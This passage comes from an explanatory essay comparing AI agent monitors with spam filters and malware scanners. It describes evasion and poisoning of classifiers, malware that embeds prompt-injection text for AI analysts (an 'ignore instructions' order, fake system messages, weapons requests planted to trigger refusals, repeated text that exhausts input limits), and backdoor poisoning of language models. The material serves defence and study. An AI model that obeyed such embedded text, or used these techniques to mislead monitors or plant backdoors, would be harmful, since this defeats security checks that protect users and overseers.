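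Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to it. They penalized the filter 1 unit for each spam message it missed and 10, 100 or 1,000 units for each legitimate message it blocked. The results below are for the 10-unit penalty.

| Sender's behaviour | Filter | Spam missed, of 481 | Legitimate mail blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|---|
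| No changes | Standard naive Bayes | 94 | 2 |
| Adds words | Standard naive Bayes | 481 | 2 |
| Adds words | Anticipates the sender | 93 | 0 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | Standard naive Bayes | 408 | 2 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | Anticipates the sender | 164 | 1 |

Anticipating the spammer's changes completely undid the damage from added words and most of the damage from synonyms. It also reduced the number of legitimate messages blocked. This is because the filter is built on the assumption that a spammer who can easily disguise a message will always do so, which makes an undisguised message less likely to be spam. The assumption is a weakness because, taken literally, it would let through some spam that the sender hadn't bothered to disguise.

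The method also assumes that each side knows the other's costs, and that the sender does not expect the filter to anticipate anything. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) call the assumption of shared knowledge unrealistic in security. They propose that the defender assign probabilities to the attacker's costs and beliefs, compute the best attack for many possible combinations, and weight each attack by its probability. This avoids relying on a single guess about the attacker, but the defender still has to choose the probabilities.

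When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammers and the filter take turns adapting, the two sides never settled on stable strategies. Spammers overused a set of innocent words until the filter stopped treating them as innocent, then moved to another set. The filter would then start treating the first set as innocent again, and the spammers would return to it. The filter that anticipated the spammers' changes still did better than the standard one in every round.

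Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, looked for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. In their model, the defender must choose unpredictably among several rules, each of which flags behaviour that would earn the attacker more than a certain amount. The attacker should imitate normal behaviour, but only the kinds that earn the most. In the bookkeeper's case, the defender might hold payments above a limit that varies unpredictably, while a thief would send bills that look like the firm's larger genuine ones. The result depends on the defender knowing what each attack is worth, which is easier to estimate for a payment than for a leaked document.

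### Evidence beyond the message

Large mail providers improved how their filters read the text and also used evidence that was harder for the sender to change.

Providers shared blacklists of network addresses known to send spam, but most lists were updated only hourly. Some spammers sent tens of millions of messages from an address before it was blocked. Others rented infected home computers to send spam, at one point for about $3 a month each. Blacklists could also block innocent people who shared an address with a spammer or later inherited it.

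Sender authentication gave providers a more stable identity to judge. Systems such as SenderID and DomainKeys Identified Mail let a receiving server check that a message came from the domain it names. Almost 40 per cent of legitimate mail complied with SenderID by 2007, three years after its release. Spammers had adopted it faster at first, by registering and authenticating their own domains. Authentication doesn't show whether a sender is honest. Its main benefit is that a provider can build a reputation for each domain and stop spammers from exploiting another domain's good reputation.

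Providers could also compare mail across many accounts. They kept trap accounts that should never receive legitimate mail and looked for messages similar to the mail that arrived there. A spammer who had found one message that got past the learned filter could no longer send identical copies to millions of people, because the matching system would detect them, so each copy had to vary and still get past the learned filter.

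User reports helped filters keep up with spammers, who changed their methods in response to what the filters caught. One way of disguising letters appeared in 5 per cent of Hotmail's spam in 2003 and had vanished by 2004, after filters began to detect it, while a trick that was harder to detect rose from 7 to 15 per cent. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received, which gave it fresh examples within days. However, anyone who can submit false reports can try to corrupt the training data.

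Other defenders tried to reduce spammers' income. Spam's profitability depends on its conversion rate, which *Spamalytics*, by Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, defines as the probability that a message leads to a sale. In 2002, Graham put the response rate for spam at no more than 15 per million messages, compared with 3,000 per million for mailed catalogues. Spam was profitable only because a million messages cost as little as $200 to send. A filter that stops 95 per cent of spam makes reaching the same number of people twenty times as expensive, and Graham expected that few spammers could afford the increase.

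*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. The researchers followed nearly a billion web addresses advertised in spam over three months in 2010 and made more than 100 purchases of medicines, replica goods and software. Domain names often cost less than a dollar, and spammers could replace a web server cheaply and quickly. But sellers needed a bank to process card payments, and three banks handled the payments for more than 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Setting up an account with a new bank took days or weeks.

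Levchenko and colleagues concluded that banks were the best place to intervene. One bank's parent company stopped serving the customer involved, but many of the sellers changed banks in the months after the study. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) also pointed out that much spam doesn't directly sell anything, so closing the accounts would not stop that spam.

### How far the comparison with agent monitors holds

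Agent monitors and spam filters both read content written partly by an adversary, who can often test messages in advance and can change them after a failure. Neither can be judged by its accuracy on ordinary material. Outside evidence helps both. The features that improved Sahami and colleagues' filter played a similar role to the vendor record in Zanolini's payment tests.

A naive Bayes filter only adds up numbers, so a spammer can change the total but cannot give the filter instructions or deceive it with a false story, as an attacker can with a language model. But a language model is better able to recognise that an advertisement for watches is still an advertisement when it contains two stray words.

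The cost of mistakes differs even more. Dalvi and colleagues describe one missed spam message as relatively insignificant, since its recipient can usually delete it in a second. If p is the probability that an item is harmful, blocking it has the lower expected cost when

p > cost of blocking a harmless item ÷ (cost of blocking a harmless item + cost of missing a harmful one)

Sahami and colleagues' threshold of 99.9 per cent suits a user who would rather see 999 junk messages than lose one legitimate message. For the bookkeeper, delaying a genuine payment might cost $10 and paying a fraudulent bill $10,000. The monitor should then hold any payment with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being fraudulent, even if the payment is almost certainly genuine.

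Such a low threshold catches more fraud, but it also produces many false alarms and makes the monitor easy to disrupt. An attacker needs to raise only slight doubt to get a payment held, whereas getting a spam filter to block a genuine message requires making it look almost certainly like spam. Blocking payments was already the easier attack in Zanolini's tests.

Spammers also need volume. If a filter misses 1 per cent of spam, it removes 99 per cent of the spammer's potential sales, which may be enough to make the business unprofitable. A thief who sends fraudulent bills may need only one to succeed. If a monitor misses each bill with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n bills gets through is

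1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a filter misses 1 per cent of fraudulent bills and each attempt is independent, a thief who sends 100 has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, because a thief can learn from failures and a defender who spots one fraudulent bill can block similar ones.

Raising the cost of each attempt is less effective against a thief than against a spammer, because a single success can be worth much more to the thief. If one fake invoice in 10,000 succeeds and brings in $10,000, each invoice earns $1 on average, while sending it costs a fiftieth of a cent at Graham's 2002 price. Lowd and Meek thought that 10,000 test messages might cost a spammer too much if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts, but a thief could cover that expense with one payment from one firm.

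Defenders also have less evidence when an attacker sends few messages. A mail provider can recognise a campaign because similar messages reach thousands of mailboxes, but a fake bill written for one firm may have no close match anywhere. Companies that run monitors for many customers can still catch attackers who reuse their text, as most of those behind the web injections in Khodayari and colleagues' survey did. They are less likely to catch someone who writes a new email for each target.

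Mail providers also get quick feedback from people who see the spam that filters miss. When an agent pays a fraudulent bill, there may be no person reading it who would notice the mistake, and the firm may learn of the fraud only when the real supplier asks for its money. Until then, the monitor's records show the payment as a correct approval.

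## Malware scanners, and malware written to mislead them

The stranger's email could carry malware instead of a bill. Malware is software written to harm whoever runs it, for example by stealing passwords. A malware scanner checks files for it, usually before they run. Malware authors, like spammers, can test their work against the defence, because most scanners are sold publicly. But they also have to disguise a program without breaking it, a constraint spammers don't face, because the malware must run to do harm.

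### From signatures to learned classifiers

The earliest scanners searched files for signatures, which are sequences of bytes that occur in a known piece of malware and, ideally, in no other program. Signatures cause few false positives, but analysts have to catch and analyse a sample before they can write one. Virus authors soon began to encrypt the body of a virus with a new key for each copy. The short routine that decrypted the body stayed the same, so scanner companies wrote signatures for the routine. Polymorphic viruses, which appeared around 1990, varied the routine as well.

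Carey Nachenberg of the antivirus company Symantec described the response in *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution* (1997). The scanner runs a suspicious file in an emulator, a computer simulated in software, until the virus has decrypted itself, then looks for the signature in the simulated memory. Emulation is slow, so the scanner has to stop at some point, and a virus could avoid detection by idling until then. Metamorphic viruses rewrote their own code with each copy, which left no constant sequence to find even after decryption.

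Scanner companies also added heuristics, rules that look for features common in malware, such as code that modifies other programs. Heuristics can catch malware that nobody has analysed yet, but they can also flag harmless programs that have the same features. Heuristics could also miss old malware in a new form. Mihai Christodorescu and Somesh Jha reported in *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns* (2003) that rewriting known viruses in very simple ways defeated three commercial scanners. Fred Cohen had proved in the 1980s that no scanner could be perfect, so developers always had to choose which errors to accept.

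A sandbox deals with disguised code by monitoring what the code does. The defender runs the program on an isolated computer, usually a virtual one, and records the files it opens and the connections it makes. Malware authors responded with programs that do nothing harmful if they detect a sandbox, or that wait for a particular date or command. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, notes that a monitored run shows only the behaviour triggered by the conditions of that run. Choi's sandbox monitors each program for 60 seconds. When a run fails, the system records the evidence as unavailable, so that nobody mistakes the failure for good behaviour.

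Andreas Moser, Christopher Kruegel and Engin Kirda (2007) built a sandbox that saved a program's state wherever its next step depended on outside information, then went back and tried the other branch. Dhilung Kirat, Giovanni Vigna and Kruegel (2014) ran malware on a physical computer with no monitoring software inside it and compared the results with those from conventional sandboxes. They found 5,835 evasive programs among 110,005 samples, about 5 per cent. The difference in behaviour exposed these programs, because harmless software has little reason to behave differently when it is monitored.

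Learned classifiers were applied to malware soon after spam, with some of the same methods. In *Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables* (2001), Matthew Schultz, Eleazar Eskin and colleagues trained naive Bayes and other classifiers on features such as the text and byte sequences inside programs. They reported that the classifiers detected more than twice as much new malware as signatures did, but also flagged some harmless programs. Like spam filters, malware classifiers can be misled by added harmless content. In 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber reported that it got most of its malware samples past a commercial scanner based on a neural network by adding material copied from a harmless program. Learned classifiers also lose accuracy as malware changes, even when nobody is attacking them specifically.

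### Language models as malware analysts

The newest scanners give the contents of a file to a language model. Choi compared two ways of doing this on 1,195 programs with six models. In one, the model read the evidence and gave a verdict. In the other, the model only listed claims about the program, such as "contains a network address", and a fixed formula turned the claims into a verdict. Each claim earns the weight of its category multiplied by a factor for its severity, from 0.55 for the mildest to 1.5 for the most severe:

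score = Σ (category weight × severity factor)

The weights and factors below are Choi's, but the program is invented.

| Claim by the model | Weight | Severity factor | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses sensitive system functions | 2.2 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Shows signs of packing (compressed or encrypted code) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| Contains a network address | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Carries a trusted publisher's signature | −1.5 | 1.5 | −2.25 |
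| Total | | | 2.70 |

Choi set the boundary between harmless and suspicious separately for each model, and the boundary between suspicious and malicious at twice that value. If the boundaries were 2.4 and 4.8, this program would count as suspicious. Without the claim about the trusted publisher, it would score 4.95 and count as malicious. Instructions in the file cannot change the formula, but a file that got the model to make one false claim could still change the verdict.

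Letting the model decide was more accurate than applying the formula for all six models, by between 3.7 and 20.9 percentage points. It also lost less recall when Choi removed telltale fields from the evidence. But with the formula, anyone could see which claims had produced a verdict, and Choi could apply a revised formula to old records without running the model again, even for two models that their provider had since withdrawn. For an invoice monitor, taking the final decision away from the model makes the decision easier to audit but doesn't by itself make it more accurate.

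### Why a working program is hard to disguise

Most research on misleading classifiers concerns images, although few people have a reason to disguise a picture of a cat. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, attribute this partly to the difficulty of changing a program without breaking it. They describe an attack on a classifier f as a search for a change r to an input x:

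find the smallest r for which f(x + r) ≠ f(x) and x + r ∈ D

The first condition requires the verdict to change, and the second requires the altered input to belong to D, the set of valid inputs. The second condition hardly matters for images, because a picture with altered pixels is still a picture. But most random changes to a program make it crash or behave differently. If an attacker replaces the function that writes a file with one that reads a file, the verdict may change, but the malware no longer works as intended.

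Programs also can't be changed gradually, as images can. An attacker with access to an image classifier can calculate whether lightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's error, then shift all the pixels by amounts too small for a person to see. A program's requests to the operating system are distinct actions, such as reading or writing a file, with nothing in between, so the calculation gives the attacker much less guidance. The altered program must also run correctly on victims' computers, with whatever inputs it receives there.

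These difficulties make some disguises much harder to create than others. Rosenberg and colleagues cite an earlier attack of their own, in which adding text to the end of a program was far easier than adding system requests, which required a purpose-built framework. A defender can exploit this difference by relying on what the program needs in order to do harm and giving little weight to material it could do without.

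The constraint makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2020), Fabio Pierazzi, Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues automatically produced thousands of working Android apps that evaded a malware classifier and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app.

A scanner can also lose its advantage by reading only part of a file. Programs range from a few kilobytes to several gigabytes, but many classifiers take a fixed-size input. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a harmless 100-megabyte program with malicious code added near the end. If the scanner truncates the file before that code, the classifier receives the same input as it would for the harmless version. Improving the classifier would not help, because the malicious code never reaches it.

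The stranger who writes to the bookkeeper has an easier task than a malware author in one respect. An email can make the same false claim in any number of ways, and bad wording won't make it crash. But the fraud only works if the payment reaches an account the thief controls, so the thief cannot change the account number in the payment call. This helps explain why simply comparing that number with the vendor record was so useful in Zanolini's tests.

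### The same bytes, read in two ways

A scanner can examine every byte of a file and still be wrong about what the file will do. Network monitors, which copy passing traffic and search it for signs of attack, have the same problem. Data cross a network in packets, small pieces that the receiving computer puts back together. The monitor has to put them together too, but Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham showed in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998) that it could not always determine how the receiver would do so. Operating systems treated damaged or overlapping packets differently, and a packet that passed the monitor might never reach the receiver.

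Suppose the monitor is looking for the word "theft". In what Ptacek and Newsham called an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the receiver throws away, so it might see the harmless "thXeft" while the receiver gets "theft". In an evasion attack, a term they used more narrowly than usual, the monitor throws away a packet that the receiver accepts. Ptacek and Newsham tested four leading commercial monitors, and all four were vulnerable. They also pointed out that such a monitor fails open. It only watches copies of the traffic, so if an attacker overloads it, the traffic keeps flowing uninspected.

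The monitor was searching the wrong text, so more signatures would not have fixed this. In *Network Intrusion Detection: Evasion, Traffic Normalization, and End-to-End Protocol Semantics* (2001), Mark Handley, Vern Paxson and Christian Kreibich proposed a better solution, a normaliser that sits in the path of the traffic and rewrites or drops ambiguous packets so that the monitor and the receiver can interpret what gets through in only one way.

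Normalising has drawbacks. The normaliser must keep up with all the traffic, and rewriting packets can break features that honest senders use. It must also store the state of many connections, which gives an attacker something new to overload. In 2003, Umesh Shankar and Paxson suggested leaving the traffic alone and instead learning how each computer on the network treats ambiguous packets, so that the monitor can treat them the same way.

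File scanners had the same fault many years later. In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (2012), Suman Jana and Vitaly Shmatikov looked for files that a scanner and the application opening them would interpret differently. They found 45 ways to exploit such differences, and all 36 popular scanners they tested were vulnerable to some of them. Attackers didn't have to disguise the malicious code itself, so even viruses that every scanner normally detected could get through.

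An agent and its monitor can also read different things. A web page's code often includes text that a browser does not display, so an agent working from a screenshot and a monitor working from the code have different evidence about the same page. A monitor that accepts less text than the agent may miss the end of a long document that the agent reads in full. Even when both receive identical text, they may interpret it differently, and ordinary language has no standard that a normaliser could use to settle the meaning.

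### The scanner as a target

Scanners have to parse hundreds of file formats automatically, as soon as a file arrives, and many of the files are deliberately malformed. For many years scanners did this with the highest privileges on the machine, so a bug in the scanner could give an attacker more power than the malware would have gained by running normally.

*How to Compromise the Enterprise Endpoint* (2016), by Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, described critical flaws in Symantec's products, including Norton antivirus. Sending someone an email could be enough to exploit them, because the scanner examined the message before the recipient opened it. On Windows, some of the vulnerable code ran in the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls everything else. Symantec also used open-source code for unpacking files that it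 had not updated for at least seven years.

In May 2017, Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich, also of Project Zero, found a flaw in the scanning engine that Microsoft supplied with Windows. The flaw was in a component that interpreted scripts inside suspicious files, with full system privileges and no sandbox. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days, but every other part of the engine that read hostile files had the same privileges.

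Microsoft changed the design in October 2018. Its post *Windows Defender Antivirus can now run in a sandbox* described how the company had split the scanner into two processes. One kept the high privileges needed to inspect the machine and remove malware. The other, which had very few privileges, did the dangerous work of reading files. The company said it had seen no real attacks on Defender of the kind researchers had demonstrated. Splitting the program took a lot of work because the two processes had to exchange information without slowing the computer down.

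The split limits what an attacker gains by taking over the part that reads files, but the attacker could still make that part report that a malicious file is clean. A sandbox therefore protects the computer better than it protects the accuracy of the scan result. Similarly, misleading a monitor that reads a stranger's email is less dangerous if the monitor cannot send money or run commands, but it can still approve the wrong payment.

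Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes set-ups in which a language model examines a malware sample by operating the analyst's software, sometimes with permission to run shell commands. An attacker who could use the sample to steer such a model might obtain a false verdict and also gain access to the analyst's computer.

### Malware with text for AI analysts

Since 2025, some malware has included sentences meant for a language model that inspects it. Attackers can put this text in code comments, which the computer skips when it runs the program, or in data the program never uses. The text doesn't change what the malware does, so attackers can add it without breaking the program. Ptacek and Newsham would call this an insertion attack, because the model takes in something the computer ignores. Removing comments before the model reads the code would not solve the problem. Clive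 Robinson pointed out in a comment on Schneier's post *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) that a model also reads variable names as text, though the computer treats them only as labels.

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces the practice through 84 samples from four malware families, which the security group Cisco Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top of the script, addressed to AI systems, describes it as doing something harmless. Over the next 15 months, the comment appeared word for word in nine unrelated scripts by at least four authors. Copying it took little effort, so its spread does not show that it had worked for anyone.

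In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded a program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners at once. The program contained text telling an AI model to ignore its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Skynet also checked for signs of a virtual machine in six ways, so its author had prepared for older automated analysis as well as AI models. Otherwise it seemed half finished. It displayed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it to anyone, and Check Point Research thought it might be an experiment.

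A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analysed a complete tool for spying on Apple computers and attributed it with high confidence to a group of attackers aligned with North Korea. The program could steal browser data and stored passwords, and it let its operator run commands on the victim's machine. It also contained 38 fabricated system messages, formatted to look as if they came from the software that passes a sample to a language model. The messages reported problems such as expired access, full disks and repeated failures, but included no instruction to call the file safe. SentinelLABS concluded that they were meant to make the model doubt its own session and abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse it.

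Other malware is written to trigger a refusal more directly. Shai-Hulud is a worm (a program that copies itself from one victim to the next) that spreads through the public collections of code that programmers build on. Dataminr, a company that tracks security threats, says the worm's alleged source code was published on May 12, 2026. According to OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source*, the code contained a string intended to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from analysing it.

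The Hades malware, a relative of Shai-Hulud, appeared in June 2026 in Python packages, many of them tools for biology or AI. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that the security company Socket first found 37 infected files across 19 packages and then 23 more versions. The malicious script began with a comment containing fake system instructions and a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons. The attackers apparently wanted a model scanning the file to refuse the request and never read the code below it. The weakness comes from a safety measure, since developers train models to refuse such requests.

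By September, an established espionage group had tried the same thing. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used in the opening phase of an attack on a Ukrainian target. A comment in the script contained a forbidden request about weapons, while the code below it installed a program for delivering further malware. ESET took the comment as a sign that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. In earlier attacks, the group had checked whether a victim's computer was running common analysis tools. ESET also cites a package whose main file repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model scanning it would reach its input limit before the malicious part.

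### Whether the text works

Skynet's prompt injection failed when Check Point Research gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both models carried on with the analysis. Check Point's *AI Evasion* adds that the company's own analysis system flagged the file as malicious and listed the attempted prompt injection among its findings, so the text added to the evidence against the file.

The messages in Gaslight are evidence of an attempt to stop a model, but no one has reported testing whether they would succeed. When SentinelLABS published its analysis, none of the conventional scanners on VirusTotal detected the file. Those scanners don't follow written instructions, so the messages cannot explain why they missed it. Apple's built-in scanner did detect it, using the simplest kind of signature, a rule that matches only that exact file. Instructions written in the file cannot override such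 a rule, but changing a single byte of the file would avoid a match.

The evidence for Hades is informal. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that the chat paused when one person asked Anthropic's Fable model to scan the file. The article calls this test unscientific, and a scanner configured for malware may respond differently from a chat service. A pause helps the attacker only if the surrounding software, or a hurried programmer, treats an unfinished scan as a clean result.

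In the account Schneier quotes, Socket expected the Hades comment to work only on poorly built systems that pass the beginning of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. Pattern matching, tools that parse the code and sandboxes would still detect the malware. This is a strong argument for combining methods, since a comment that stops a language model has no effect on tools that don't use one. Someone who only asks a chatbot whether a package is safe doesn't have those other checks.

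Fetterman provides the only broad measurement. The best techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of test runs, and Fetterman describes the overall effect as inconsistent. A 35 per cent success rate is far too low for an attacker who has to get past a good scanner on the first attempt, but it is high for a few lines of text that take almost no effort to add. Repeating the analysis would help if failures were independent from run to run, but much less if the same model failed every time on the same file.

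Fetterman also argues that the text is always detectable, because it has to be in plain language for the model to read it. Malware authors can encrypt the rest of a program, but they have to leave this part exposed. A simple signature would catch all nine scripts that reused the FRUITSHELL comment. However, visible text can still be hard to recognise as an attack. The same message can take many forms, and Gaslight's fake error reports contain no telltale command. Searching for suspicious phrases can also flag harmless files, as it flagged harmless web pages in Khodayari and colleagues' survey.

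Public cases may make the defence look better than it is, because researchers can report only malware that somebody noticed, and a sample that misled every AI analyst would be less likely to appear in their reports. These cases may also exaggerate the threat, since attackers include many tricks that do little, and a misleading comment shows only what its author hoped it would do. Neither bias applies to controlled tests such as Fetterman's, in which the tester already knows that the file is malicious.

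Fetterman and SentinelLABS give tool developers nearly the same advice, which is to treat everything inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. Choi's system tries to do this by marking text from the program as untrusted and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. Such a label makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out, as David C argued about prompt injection in general. SentinelLABS goes further and tells developers to be ready to keep hostile content away from the model altogether.

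## When hostile content becomes training data

Developers can't always keep hostile content away from a model, because they need that content to train the next version. Spam, malware and fraud keep changing, so developers retrain most learned detectors on recent examples, some of which attackers wrote. Evasion gets one bad email past a monitor, but poisoning the training data can change the monitor's verdicts on many later emails, including ones the attacker has not yet written.

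### The labelling loop

Suppose the company that supplies the bookkeeper's monitor retrains it every month on traffic from all its customers. An outsider can influence nearly every step of that retraining.

| Step | In the invoice example | How an outsider can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector sees content | The monitor reads an email and checks a payment | Writes the email |
| The company saves some of the content | It keeps blocked payments and a sample of approved ones | Sends many emails, or opens many accounts, to fill more of the sample |
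| Someone or something labels it | The bookkeeper overrides a block, a contractor reviews a case, or another model gives a verdict | Files false reports, becomes a contractor, or deceives an honest labeller |
| The company trains a new version | The monitor's weights change to fit the labels | Only through the saved examples |
| The company tests the new version | It runs the monitor on cases with known answers | Gets examples into the test, if the cases come from the same traffic |
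| The new version goes into service | The monitor checks next month's payments | Sees what now gets through, and adapts |

Labels can be wrong even when no one has lied to the company about them. If the company retrains the monitor before anyone discovers that an approved bill was fraudulent, it trains the monitor to treat such fraud as harmless.

### Poisoned spam filters

Correct labels don't make the loop safe either. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, using emails that the filter's owner correctly labelled as spam. They assumed that an organisation periodically retrains the filter on everyone's mail, and that an attacker can choose the body of an email but not its headers.

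SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0, typical of legitimate mail, to 1, typical of spam:

score = share of spam with the word ÷ (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

It then moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value and combines the most informative scores to classify the message as legitimate, spam or unsure.

Suppose the training mail contains 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "plumber" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its spam score is 0.09. If 100 new spam messages all contain the word, the score rises to 0.67, and genuine mail from plumbers begins to look suspicious. The score of a word that was already in 2,000 messages of each kind barely changes, from 0.50 to 0.51. The attack works because most words that distinguish one person's mail from another's are fairly rare.

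In the experiment, attack emails full of ordinary words made up 1 per cent of a training set of 10,000 messages. The retrained filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail, and the researchers thought most users would gain nothing by keeping it. The attack was larger than its share of messages implies, because the attack emails were so long. At 2 per cent of messages, they contained more than six times as much text as all the other training mail together. A check on message length might have caught them, although Nelson and colleagues expected attackers to find ways round such checks.

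A narrower attack aimed to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent 300 emails to a filter trained on 5,000 messages. Guessing 30 per cent of the words in each target message was enough to change the filter's classification of 60 per cent of the 20 targets.

The researchers tried two defences. One trained a small filter with and without each new message, and rejected the message if it made the filter noticeably worse. This caught every email from the broad attack and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it could not detect emails from the narrow attack, because they affected the filtering of a message that had not yet arrived. It also required repeated training runs for each message, which is practical for a filter that counts words but much less so for a large language model.

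The other defence reset the filter's thresholds after each round of training, on the theory that poisoning raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together. This stopped the filter from classifying legitimate mail as spam, but made it classify almost all spam as unsure.

Spammers have also tried to corrupt training labels. Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) describes at least four large-scale attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Organised groups reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping the next version of the filter would let similar messages through. Bursztein gives no figure for the damage, so the account is good evidence that attackers try this but weak evidence that it works.

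Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, recommends three protections. The first is to limit how much any user or network address can contribute to the training data, for example by giving less weight to each additional report from the same person. The second is to run the new classifier beside the old one on the same traffic and look for unexpected differences. The third is to require each new version to pass a "golden" test set of selected attacks and normal content before release.

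False reports can also harm innocent people. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower CNN's app in app store rankings. Bursztein therefore advises against letting user reports trigger a penalty directly. In the invoice example, a supplier could report a competitor's genuine bills as fraudulent.

### Malware classifiers that learn from shared files

Makers of malware classifiers need tens or hundreds of millions of labelled programs, and many get them from services where anyone can upload a file. The labels usually come from running several existing scanners on each file. An attacker can choose what to upload but can't easily control the labels.

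Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, tested whether an attacker could corrupt a classifier by controlling training files but not their labels. They used a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. They added a trigger to harmless programs, which kept their correct label of harmless. The classifier learned to associate the trigger with harmless software, and then accepted malware that carried it.

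The training set contained 600,000 Windows programs, half of them harmless, and the researchers altered 6,000 of them, or 1 per cent. When they could change any feature the classifier used, the classifier caught less than 3 per cent of the marked malware, all of which it would have caught before. Its accuracy on unmarked files changed by less than 0.1 per cent on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

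Altering a real program without breaking it was much harder. A general tool could safely change only 17 of the 2,351 features, and under this limit the poisoned classifier still caught 56 per cent of marked malware. With a stealthier pattern, chosen to resemble ordinary software, the classifier caught 83 per cent, but the defences did much worse against this pattern.

| Defence | Stronger attack: poisoned files removed, of 6,000 | Harmless files also discarded | Stealthier attack: poisoned files removed, of 6,000 | Harmless files also discarded |
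|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, which looks for unusual files | 6,000 | 11,480 | 204 | 8,927 |
| Clustering, which looks for tight groups | 3,372 | 93,430 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Spectral signatures, which look for a statistical trace | 961 | 44,999 | 328 | 45,000 |

The isolation forest dealt with the stronger attack but also discarded about 4 per cent of the harmless files. Against the stealthier attack, clustering discarded more than a third of the harmless files and still left most of the poisoned ones. The researchers had made the task easier by limiting the defences to the 32 most important features. When the isolation forest used all the features, it found about 1 per cent of the poisoned files. Manual vetting would be more reliable, but it needs specialists, and there are far too many files for them to check.

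An attacker with a narrower goal may be harder to notice. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) considers malware authors who protect only their own family of programs from detection, so the classifier still catches other malware.

Shared labels have also been wrong outside the laboratory. The AI Vulnerability Database, or AVID (2023), records a case in which someone used a tool to generate many variants of a piece of ransomware, and the variants then appeared on VirusTotal. Some of them would not run, but scanners still labelled them as the same ransomware. A model trained on those labels would have learned to recognise broken files as a threat. Agreement among several scanners is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can all make the same mistake.

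### How much poison a language model needs

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, from a vast amount of text, much of it from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of that text to corrupt the model, so the attack would become impractical as training sets grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smallest models on half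 and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 or 500 at every model size, and at about the same stage of training. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

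The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. If the result carries over to monitors, a supplier cannot prevent poisoning just by collecting data from more customers. However, the researchers wrote both the triggered requests and the answers, whereas an outsider who sends emails to a monitor controls the content but usually not the label.

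Gibberish is also easy to teach a model. Anthropic says the study team chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training, and that earlier work had found more complex behaviour harder to implant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

The constant number does not apply to every kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied corrupted text that makes a model worse in general, without a trigger. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, and found that

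relative increase in perplexity on clean text ≈ C × εᵃ

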